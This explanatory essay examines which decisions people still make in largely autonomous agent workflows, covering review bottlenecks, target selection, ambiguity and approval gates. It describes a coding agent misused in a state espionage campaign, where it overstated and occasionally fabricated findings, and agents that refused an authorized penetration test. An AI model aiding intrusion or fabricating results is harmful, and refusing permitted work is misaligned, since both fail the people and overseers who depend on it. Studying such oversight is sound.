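# Which decisions still need a human in largely autonomous agent workflows

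## What makes a human decision a bottleneck

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools that act on the world. To fix a faulty program, for example, it can run the program, read the error message, edit a file and run the program again, without anyone spelling out the steps. An agent workflow is the whole sequence from choosing a task to putting its result into use, with agents doing most of the steps. By late 2026, a strong agent can often finish programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and it can also test the work, submit it and answer a reviewer's objections. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a press report that Minions, a system at the payments company Stripe, produces more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) a week. People still make certain decisions in these workflows,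 and the pace of the whole workflow can depend on how fast they make them.

### One change, from request to release

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team at OpenAI spent five months building a product in which agents wrote every line of code. An engineer describes a task, such as fixing a bug that users have reported. The agent checks the current state of the code, reproduces the bug and records a video of the failure. It writes a fix, operates the application to confirm that the fix works, and records a second video. Then it opens a pull request. Other agents review the change, and the first one revises it until they have no more objections. The agent also repairs any failure in the build, the automatic step that assembles the program from its source. Finally, it merges the change into the shared code, and the change goes out with the product. The agent turns to a person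 "only when judgment is required".

Three engineers, later seven, got about 1,500 pull requests through this process. Lopopolo says their remaining work was to set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria (statements of what the result must do) and validate outcomes. This is a vendor's account of its own tool, used on an internal trial product that the team started from an empty folder and designed for agents throughout. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment.

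People still make five kinds of decisions in such a workflow. The first is target selection, such as choosing which of forty open bugs the agent should take on. The second is resolving ambiguity. A request to "make the export faster" could mean that the first page should appear sooner or that the whole file should finish sooner, and the two readings lead to different code. The third is verification, which means checking whether the finished export is correct, or at least good enough to use. The fourth is risk acceptance, as when an authorized manager releases a change to the payment code knowing that it might fail, and takes responsibility if it does. The fifth is an override, as when an engineer cancels a release that the automated system has already scheduled.

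Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models. The best-known scheme, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The scheme includes an older ten-step scale for decisions. Near the middle of that scale, the machine carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, and one step higher, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time.

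The scheme is good at recording who does what, but it doesn't record how much work each person receives or why they are involved. Both matter a great deal when agents produce most of the work. A reviewer who receives fifteen changes a day is assigned the same level as one who receives twenty-five, even if the second can never catch up. Similarly, a reviewer required by law gets the same level as one kept on out of habit.

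### Present, required, or setting the pace

"Human in the loop" can describe three quite different situations.

In the first, a person is present and may watch, comment or nudge the agent, but the work would go ahead without them. This seems to be common in public code repositories. Summing up earlier studies, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review at all. When people get involved, they often steer the agent rather than independently review what it submitted. The OpenAI engineers were in a similar position, since they could review pull requests but did not have to.

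In the second situation, the workflow requires the person's decision at a gate, a point where work stops until someone approves the next step. A workflow diagram is poor evidence of whether a gate actually stops work. Jarmak borrows four conditions from an interdisciplinary framework for oversight. The person must be able to stop or change the action, must see the relevant evidence before the action takes effect, must be free to judge without a forced default or an impossible queue, and must intend to do the job. Jarmak's own approval queue failed the audit because missing components let scripts bypass the step where they should have waited for a person, so the workflow did not depend on that person's decision.

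The third situation is a human bottleneck, a decision made by people whose limited capacity sets the pace of the whole workflow. A required decision is not always a bottleneck. If an approver gets three requests a day and clears each in ten minutes, the approval step adds almost no delay. People can also be the bottleneck when their review is not required. The OpenAI team had dropped compulsory review, but Lopopolo writes that "our bottleneck became human QA capacity", meaning the time people had to try out the product and check whether it worked properly. The team responded by letting the agent read the application's screens, logs and performance figures so that it could do more of the checking itself.

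### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose agents produce λ changes a day and one reviewer can handle μ a day. Over the long run, output is the smaller of the two. Once λ exceeds μ, output stays at μ however fast the agents become, and unreviewed changes accumulate.

Delay sets in well before that point. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team's attention as a single server with work lining up for it. In their formula the average wait before a review starts is the product of three factors: a congestion factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ = λ/μ is the share of capacity in use; a variability factor (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean; and the average review time, 1/μ. In the simplest textbook case changes arrive at random and review times are random too, with c equal to 1, so the variability factor drops out. Adding the time of the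 review itself gives the average total time W that a change spends in the system:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × 1/μ + 1/μ = 1/(μ − λ)

If a reviewer can handle 20 changes a day and 15 arrive, each change takes an average of 1/(20 − 15) = 0.2 days to get through. With 19 arrivals a day, it takes a full day, so increasing the workload by just over a quarter multiplies the delay by five. With 25 arrivals a day, there is no stable average because the backlog grows by 5 changes a day. After twenty working days the backlog is 100 changes, a week's work for the reviewer even if nothing new arrives.

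Uneven review times make delays worse. If most reviews are quick but a few take hours, c² might be 4. The variability factor is then 2.5, and the delay at 19 arrivals a day rises from one day to about 2.4. Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI assistance to make task times more uneven, because the typical task gets shorter while some errors slip past review and come back later as time-consuming rework. The average time per task can therefore fall while the average wait rises, a gap they call the "variance wedge".

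In the model, an overloaded team can keep up only if AI saves enough of its time after checking and repairs are counted, which faster drafting alone does not guarantee. Suppose a team has eight hours of attention a day and receives ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. If checking an AI draft and repairing its later failures takes half an hour on average, the team keeps up once it sends more than four of the ten tasks to the AI. If checking and repair take 54 minutes, the team is overloaded even when the AI drafts everything.

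The textbook formula doesn't account for how reviewers adapt to congestion. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a rational reviewer under congestion examines fewer drafts and spends less time even on the risky ones, since every minute on one draft delays all the others. Measured capacity then rises because drafts get less scrutiny. A figure like "20 changes a day" therefore means little without a stated standard of review.

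The arrival rate is also partly a choice, because many workflows send people only the cases that a rule picks out, and whoever writes the rule influences how long the queue gets. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, calculates the expected wait for a team of several operators as the probability that a new case has to wait at all, divided by the team's spare capacity. A rule that sends more cases to people therefore lengthens the wait only a little when operators have time to spare, but enormously when they are nearly full, so whoever sets the rule needs to know the staffing. The same reasoning limits the number of machines that one person can supervise. If no operator is free in time, SARC refuses the action, so a shortage of people reduces output but doesn't weaken the safeguard.

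### Evidence from software firms

The most detailed evidence on whether review is the limit in practice comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, who used work records from hundreds of firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They found that agents raised coding productivity, but that only part of the gain reached finished software and that code review accounted for the shortfall. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the figures from the November version, which covers 655 firms. After a firm adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the second result was borderline. The time from submission to approval grew by 56.1%, because changes waited longer for a reviewer and the review itself took longer. With more arrivals and slower service, both terms of the queue formula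 changed in the direction that lengthens waits.

Contrary to the model of the rational reviewer, these reviewers wrote more comments on each change. Firms moved labor from coding into review, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, who had expected rubber-stamping, accepted this but cautioned that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most and that bug reports are a poor measure of outages. Both reservations seem fair. The study is good evidence that careful review slows down under load, but it gives less support to the claim that review stays careful at other firms.

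The same narrowing appears in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that successive generations of AI tools had raised coding activity by a cumulative 180%, the number of projects by 50% and actual releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap between coding and releases to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. But they also found no increase in total usage across four app marketplaces, so a shortage of users could be holding releases back as well as a shortage of reviewers.

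In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though the survey's sponsor sells AI code review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined documents from vendors, open-source maintainers and others, and found that review capacity was the only problem to come up in every category of source. In one of those documents, the open-source project Ghostty explains that agents have removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" that held back low-effort contributions when writing code was slower.

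Adding AI reviewers has not obviously fixed this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up with pull requests. The most overwhelmed teams may have been the first to try the tools, which could hide a benefit. But if AI review made keeping up much easier, a survey this large would probably show some sign of it.

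### Ability, authority and custom

A human decision can set the pace of a workflow whether or not an agent could take it over. The decision may stay with people because the agent cannot make it well (ability), because the agent is not allowed to make it (authority), or because nobody has changed the arrangement (custom). All three look alike from the outside, since in each case a person approves a change, but the evidence for each is different.

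Comparing agents with people on cases with known answers can show whether a decision needs a human's ability. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on detecting bugs and concluded that they were not ready to run a software factory alone, especially on large proprietary code bases, although they caught many bugs that developers would otherwise miss. Results like this apply to the models tested, so they become outdated quickly. A fair test also has to score the people, because if an agent misses a third of the bugs, that doesn't justify keeping a reviewer who misses half.

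An agent that seems to lack ability sometimes only lacks information. It may reason well enough but not know what the customer said on the phone. Lopopolo says that knowledge in chat threads or in people's heads effectively doesn't exist for the agent, and the team responded by writing more of it down in the repository. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bottleneck is moving from solving tasks to communicating with agents, supervising them and checking their output. In its account, people and agents work out together what is wanted, often while the work is under way, so human involvement is not a stopgap for immature models. If this is right, better models will reduce the number of decisions that need a person, but some will remain.

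Authority makes a human decision a bottleneck when rules or permissions would force even a flawless agent to wait. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any, whereas GitHub's reviewer agent can approve them. The agents do much the same job but have different permissions. Some rules are laws, such as the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which does not yet apply. Other rules are reactions to accidents. For example, one engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at a company that now requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code, because such code had caused outages. A rule like this begins with doubt about the agent's ability, but it can easily remain in force after better models remove that doubt.

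Custom is the hardest of the three to establish, because the evidence for it is mostly that no rule requires a person and no test shows that a person does better. A step may be useful even if nobody has tested it. A comparable workflow that runs without the step is much better evidence, which is why the OpenAI team's optional review is interesting despite its special circumstances. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes furthest in questioning the need for human review. It proposes that agents sign off on most changes, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. On that view, much current review is custom.

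The main objection is that review does more than find bugs. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists design alignment, knowledge transfer and ownership among review's purposes, and raises the question of what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. A team that drops a "customary" reviewer might notice only a year later that nobody understands the code. The paper also says that having a person read every line limits the agents' output to what people can review, and it recommends varying the checks with the risk. Varying the checks seems the stronger position, at least until someone has measured how removing the reviewer affects those other purposes. The gain in speed is easier to predict, since it depends on how much of the total time review takes.

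Most workplaces probably keep a human in a decision for a mix of reasons. The practical way to separate them is to ask whether the human would be removed if the agent became more capable, if a rule changed, or if somebody decided to try working without one. Few organizations seem able to answer this. In the survey that Kerner describes, only 14% of respondents worked somewhere with clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

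## Choosing the target

Target selection means deciding what an agent should work on or which system it should act on. The agent often receives the target as a single line, such as "fix the crash on the login page", but someone has to make three decisions before writing that line. The first is the goal, such as whether to spend this month on reliability or on a feature that customers keep asking for. The second is the next item, such as which open bug to fix now. The third is entitlement, the right to act on that item, since the crash may come from code that another company owns.

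Agents may get better at choosing goals and items, and comparing their choices with people's can show roughly whether they have. But skill doesn't entitle an agent to act, just as a locksmith who can open any door still needs the owner's permission. So a person may have to decide what an agent is entitled to target, even where the agent would pick better bugs.

The best public accounts of who chose the target come from computer security and mathematics. The two fields are useful to compare because breaking into a network without permission is a crime, while anyone may attempt an open problem in mathematics.

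### What people decided in an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on organizations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

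People entered the targets and then decided whether to move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and what data to take and keep. Between these decisions, the agents worked largely alone, on several targets at a time. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort.

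The human part could be brief, as two timed examples show. In one, the agent worked for one to four hours, and the operator then took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve exploitation. In the other, the agent worked for two to six hours, and the operator then took five to twenty minutes to review its work and approve the final selection of data.

People therefore chose the goal and the organizations, but they left many smaller choices to the agents. Inside a network, the agents worked out which systems mattered and sorted data by its intelligence value, then gave the operator a summary with recommendations. Human control over stolen credentials may also have been more limited than Anthropic's overview suggests. In the overview, people authorized the use of these credentials in general. In the more detailed account, they reviewed the credentials but had to approve access only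 to particularly sensitive systems. None of these approvals entitled the group to act, because they were internal controls and the systems' owners had not given permission.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the group kept people at these points. The reason may have been authority, since a state sponsor might want control over steps that could expose the operation. There is better evidence that the model's ability was limited. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Every claimed result needed careful checking, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors are a reason to have people verify results, but they don't show much about whether agents could have chosen the targets.

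According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some security researchers and AI practitioners called Anthropic's report "made up" and others accused the company of overstating the incident. In Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complains that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other defenders can search for in their own records. Beaumont is right that the report has none, so outsiders have little to check its claims against.

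Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports criticism of the percentage. Anthropic bases the estimate on the tempo, volume and pattern of requests. If operations are counted, software that performs several a second will get a very high share even if people did most of the difficult thinking. Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own service. The operators may have spent weeks deciding which 30 organizations to target, and none of that time would be reflected in the 10 to 20% attributed to people. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic agreed with outside experts that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people.

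The division of decisions is more credible than the percentage, though it comes from one company's analysis of a single campaign. It doesn't depend on how one measures effort, and it fits the skeptics' view that skilled operators are needed.

### Who sets the limits in authorized testing

Organizations also pay people to attack their systems. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, and a bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. In both, the system's owner sets a scope, which states what testers may touch and what they may do to it. The work can look much like a real attack. The main difference is that someone with the right to give permission has done so before the work starts.

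In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested professionals and AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work. On the same networks they ran six existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent assigns jobs to other agents and a separate module checks their findings. They gave more points for flaws that were more severe and more technically difficult.

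The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and nine of its 11 findings were valid. The other version finished seventh, with six valid findings out of 11. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. The sample was too small for a statistical test, and ten hours is short for work that usually takes one to two weeks. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is probably out of date, but the arrangement around the agents is of more lasting interest.

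People set every outer limit on the agents' work. The approved scope listed 12 subnets (separately addressed parts of the network), and everything else was out of bounds, including the university's other systems and those of its suppliers. The university's disclosure policy gave testers legal protection and prohibited disruptive or destructive actions. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could end a session, while someone from the IT department watched the network. No agent left the scope, but the study can't show whether the agents would have stayed within it unwatched.

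Within those limits, the agents chose what to examine next, and here the study did find a gap in ability. The researchers took four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then retested it with hints at five levels of detail. It found each flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS struggled to recognize what to look for but could carry out the work once it knew. Naming only the machine to look at was usually not enough. ARTEMIS also tended to report a minor flaw and move on, in one case overlooking a critical flaw in the same product.

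People had a different weakness. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately assigned another agent to anything interesting. Most of the professionals found two of the flaws, but nearly every other flaw was found by only one or two of them. No single person or agent seems to have reliably judged where to look, which favors trying many targets at once over perfecting the choice.

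Two of the existing agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task even though the university had authorized it. A legitimate test and a crime can consist of the same actions, so an agent cannot tell from the task alone whether it is authorized. Somebody has to tell the agent, and the agent needs grounds to believe them.

*We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that XBOW's agents submitted more than 1,060 vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounty programs, with "No human in the loop for any of it." Ziegler writes for XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, so this is a vendor's claim about its own product. It applies only to finding and exploiting the flaws. Ziegler also says that people reviewed the findings for compliance before submission and that customers specify what the agents should and shouldn't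 do, so people still granted the permission.

XBOW differs from the university study in how it enforces the scope. Its software vets each action before it runs and blocks traffic to systems outside the permitted set. Ziegler argues that agents work too fast for anyone to rely on a person to notice a problem and press a stop button in time. That seems right when the boundary can be written as a list of systems. But the software doesn't help if the customer lists a system that belongs to someone else, because it would then permit traffic to that system.

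### Who chose the problem in AI-run research

In October 2026 an Anthropic model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

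The statement doesn't identify who chose the problem. Someone may have given 3-SAT to the model and then left it alone, or the model may have picked it under a broader instruction. The first is more likely, because a person or the company set the target in the cases that AI companies have described more fully. OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time, which would make sense if both companies were working through the same famous open problems, though two models with a free choice might also have settled on a famous problem. Either way, "no human input" describes the search for the algorithm, so it isn't evidence that an agent chose its own research goal.

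Anthropic gives a fuller account of a different result, a new lower bound that Claude found while working on the unproved Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subordinate agents and found the bound. His other messages were mostly encouragement, which Anthropic thinks helped because the model had at first doubted that it could make meaningful progress.

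Sumner made two choices that mattered, and neither required mathematics. The first was which problem to work on, and the second was to continue after 650 failures. Continuing is also target selection, because it means deciding that the same problem still deserves the next block of effort. An agent that gives up too early has misjudged the target. That looks like a lack of ability, but a simple rule such as "always try at least twice" might have prevented it.

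The Riemann hypothesis was an odd choice by a mathematician's standards. According to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never attempt it because they would regard it as a waste of their time. That was a sensible view for people to take. An attempt is worthwhile if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of a solution and c is the cost of trying. If V is the $1 million prize for the hypothesis, an attempt that costs a year of a mathematician's time, say $100,000, needs a chance of success above 10%, while one that costs $1,000 of computing needs a chance above only 0.1%. When attempts become cheap, many problems that were bad bets become reasonable ones, and it matters much less which is tried first.

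On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro service. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

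That is a success rate of about 9%, or about 6% counting only the problems that OpenAI lists as fully solved. Each published result took about eleven attempts and, if failures cost as much as successes, cost between $1,000 and $11,000. OpenAI could afford to choose the wrong target more than nine times in ten, but a mathematician who did so would struggle to build a career.

### Must goals come from people?

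One tempting argument is that goals will always have to come from people, however good agents get. It rests on three premises: agents have no aims except those people give them, people know best what is worth doing, and only people can grant permission and answer for the outcome.

The premise about aims is roughly true of the cases above, but it supports a much weaker claim than the conclusion. If someone tells an agent to "find an important open problem and solve it", the aim comes from a person but the agent picks the problem. In the espionage campaign, people named the organizations and agents picked systems within them. The premise requires only that a person be involved at the beginning, and that person might give one instruction and never choose anything again. The premise is also slightly incomplete as a description, because nobody told Claude to doubt its chances with the Riemann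 hypothesis, but its doubt still affected how much effort went into the problem.

Whether people are the best judges of what is worth doing depends on who has the relevant knowledge. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a challenge to AI companies from von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who had once attempted a similar calculation and wanted to see a language model do one that was hard in a familiar way. Claude completed it about a month later. The target was valuable largely because of von Hippel's own experience and doubts, which no agent could have known about before the challenge was published. After that, any agent could have found the challenge and seen why it mattered, so the apparent human ability to choose the target was partly a matter of having private information.

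AI systems also make judgments of importance already. Leech and colleagues compare OpenAI's results with an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics and find 90 of those problems among the results. It is hard to tell how good the ranking is, because a problem's importance can take decades to become clear. The models presumably learned what counts as important from mathematicians' writing, so people may well be the source of the standard without being the best at applying it to thousands of items.

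"People" is also too vague an answer, because people disagree about the goal. After OpenAI's release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replies that anyone may try a math problem, even a hated corporation, and that a ban would be unenforceable once ordinary subscribers have these abilities. Since nobody owns an open problem, this reply is convincing on who may work on one.

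But some of the objections concern the goal. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, warned that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped assemble asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying it needs such tests to develop better tools for science. The company wanted to measure and improve its models, while the mathematicians wanted people to understand mathematics. Requiring people to set the goals would not settle which people should choose, and in practice the company that ran the model chose.

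The strongest reason to involve a person in choosing a target is that the target's owner must give permission. An agent can read a list of approved subnets, and software can restrict it to that list, but however capable the agent is, only someone with the authority to do so can consent on behalf of an owner such as a university. The owner can grant permission once, in writing, for thousands of machines, so the need for permission doesn't justify having a person approve each one. Who is responsible when an approval goes wrong is a larger question about accepting risk.

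Together, the premises justify having someone set the general aim and someone with authority set the limits, but not having a person choose each item, as managers still do when they assign bugs to agents one at a time. That practice needs evidence that the manager chooses better than the agents would, and without it, the manager may be choosing only out of custom.

### Whether choosing sets the pace

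There is little evidence that agents have to wait for people to choose targets. In the espionage campaign, approvals took people minutes, while the agents worked for hours. Checking doubtful findings was probably more work, though nobody has published figures for that or for the planning beforehand. In the university test, people set the scope once, before the work began. OpenAI's mathematics project had 4,000 targets ready. In Lopopolo's account, the OpenAI software team still set the priorities, but it was short of time to test the product.

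A bad choice of target rarely causes a backlog. The agents stay busy, and the waste appears later as finished work that nobody wants. Demirer and colleagues found that app usage stayed flat while releases rose, possibly because people used faster tools to build things for which there was little demand. If so, an organization could lose more in choosing targets than at any other stage, even with no backlog there.

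Target selection can also reduce the load on a later bottleneck, which is checking what the agent produces. The rule that an attempt is worthwhile when p × V > c leaves out the cost of this checking. If an attempt yields a claimed result with probability q, and each claim costs k to check, the rule becomes p × V > c + q × k. In the earlier example of a $1,000 attempt at a $1 million problem, if 9% of attempts produce a claim and each claim takes $10,000 worth of an expert's time to check, checking adds $900 to the expected cost of an attempt. The break-even chance of success then rises from 0.1% to 0.19%.

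Experts' time is a bigger problem than money. Four thousand such attempts would produce 360 claims, and perhaps only a handful of experts can check them, so someone has to choose targets carefully just to ration their time. If a computer can check the proofs, k falls to almost nothing and there is little reason not to try every target.

Even with perfect checks, security testing can't scale as freely as mathematics. A company can give a model 4,000 open problems in an afternoon, but a testing firm would need every owner's consent before aiming its agents at 4,000 networks. Bug bounty platforms make this easier by collecting standing permissions from many owners, which helps explain how XBOW could test so many systems. Outside those programs, better agents don't speed up consent, so the number of targets still depends on how quickly owners agree.

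## Settling what an ambiguous request means

A request is ambiguous when it has several readings that lead to different results. Suppose a dispatcher tells an agent to "split tomorrow's deliveries fairly between the two drivers". One of the eight deliveries is a rural trip that takes three and a half hours, and the other seven are in town and take half an hour each. If "fairly" means equal numbers, each driver makes four deliveries, but one works five hours and the other works two. If it means equal hours, both work three and a half, but one driver makes a single delivery and the other makes seven. Both readings are defensible, and an agent could carry out either one perfectly.

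A missing fact is a different problem, because it has one right answer. If the agent doesn't know how long the rural trip takes, it can check a map or ask a colleague. The dispatcher may also have no preference yet, having never considered what fairness requires when one trip is so long. If the agent then asks "which did you mean?", the dispatcher will make up an answer on the spot and may take it back on seeing the schedule. Even after everyone has agreed on equal hours, someone may doubt that the schedule achieves them, which is a question of verification.

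The remedies differ too. Better access to data supplies missing facts, and a draft schedule helps the dispatcher form a preference. When the request itself is ambiguous, the agent has to find out what the requester meant. Agents ask questions in all three cases, so a count of their questions overstates how often ambiguity is the reason.

### Why agents stop and why people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on both. The researchers sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command. Claude labeled the reasons for stopping, and the researchers merged similar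 labels.

The last column of the table shows the most plausible way to sort the reasons by ability, authority and custom, with a lack of information counted under ability. Anthropic did not sort the reasons into these categories.

| What happened | Share | Why a person was probably needed |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent stopped** | | |
| to offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Ability or custom |
| to gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | Ability (missing facts) |
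| to clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Ability (missing intent) |
| to ask for credentials or access | 12% | Authority |
| to get approval before acting | 11% | Authority or custom |
| **A person interrupted** | | |
| to supply technical context or corrections | 32% | Ability |
| because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% | Ability |
| because they had enough help to go on alone | 7% | Custom |
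| to take the next step themselves | 7% | Authority or custom |
| to change the requirements | 5% | The preference had changed or was new |

Only 13% of the stops are plainly about ambiguity. The 35% in which the agent offered a choice probably include more cases of it, but that label covers two situations. The agent may offer two ways of storing data because the request left open something the user cares about. It may also ask when either way would do, because its developers trained it to ask, and then the decision doesn't need a human.

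The figures also leave out every ambiguity that the agent missed. An agent that settles on the wrong reading without noticing carries on working. If someone catches the mistake during the session, the correction is counted with the interruptions to supply context or corrections, which also include fixes for ordinary technical errors.

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This is some evidence that Claude asks when it is uncertain, though Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

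As users gained experience, they approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Part of the change may be due to the default setting, which at the time required approval for each action until the user turned it off.

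Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models may not be the only reason. The longest uninterrupted turns among all users also grew, from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January, and they grew steadily even when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If that is right, people made some of the earlier interventions out of habit, although a growing user base and product improvements make the trend hard to interpret.

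The tool calls from customers' agents support the same conclusion. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both numbers are upper limits, because Claude sometimes mistakenly concluded that a person was involved.

All of this evidence comes from one company, mostly from software work, and from a period that ended in early 2026. A model assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

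Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Deciding what a request means is part of planning, so this evidence suggests that people still did most of it.

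In the same data, the agent took about 12 actions after an expert's prompt and about five after a novice's. The classifier rated people as experts partly because they gave precise directions, so the result is closer to a finding that agents take more actions on clear requests than to evidence that expertise itself leads to more autonomy.

By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act, a figure that matters mainly for whether such approvals count as accepting a risk. People should approve most single commands, since most are harmless. But the website Hyrax reports from Anthropic's data that users reject plans 39% of the time, which suggests that they are making a decision when they read a plan.

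When the agent offers a choice, it is less clear who decides. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one answer was reasonable, the researchers had the agent favor an option picked at random, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. With two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. Following the agent may have done no harm, since all the options were reasonable. But when an agent recommends one of the options it offers, the person's reply is weak evidence of what they independently wanted.

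### Agreeing on a plan first

An agent can also write down its reading of the request and have a person approve it before the work starts. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) audited their own use of such a process on nine features (self-contained pieces of work) in seven projects, which included programs, books and the audit paper itself. The agent first interviews the user, one question per message, and records a decision and the alternatives it discarded. It then writes a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and the user must approve each document before the next stage begins. A separate reviewer agent checks every document for a fixed list of defects. Executor agents then carry out the tasks, each limited to the files its task names.

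Writing things down exposed many open questions. On first review, the reviewer reported at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. The blocking reports cited items on the defect list 90 times. Of these citations, 22 concerned a decision that was still open or that the wrong party had made: 11 were for subjective acceptance criteria, six for decisions made unilaterally in specifications, and five for decisions left to the executor in tasks. Nobody established how many of the reported defects were real.

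After each block of tasks, the orchestrator (the coordinating agent) checked for file changes that no task had declared. It found them in 11 of 247 checks. File-syncing software caused six of the 11 cases, and an executor caused only one. Three came from changes that Abdo and Brom had asked for or authorized while the work was running. They had kept forming preferences after approving the plan, and the process had no proper route for late requests. The rules required a stop after any undeclared change, but the check stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases.

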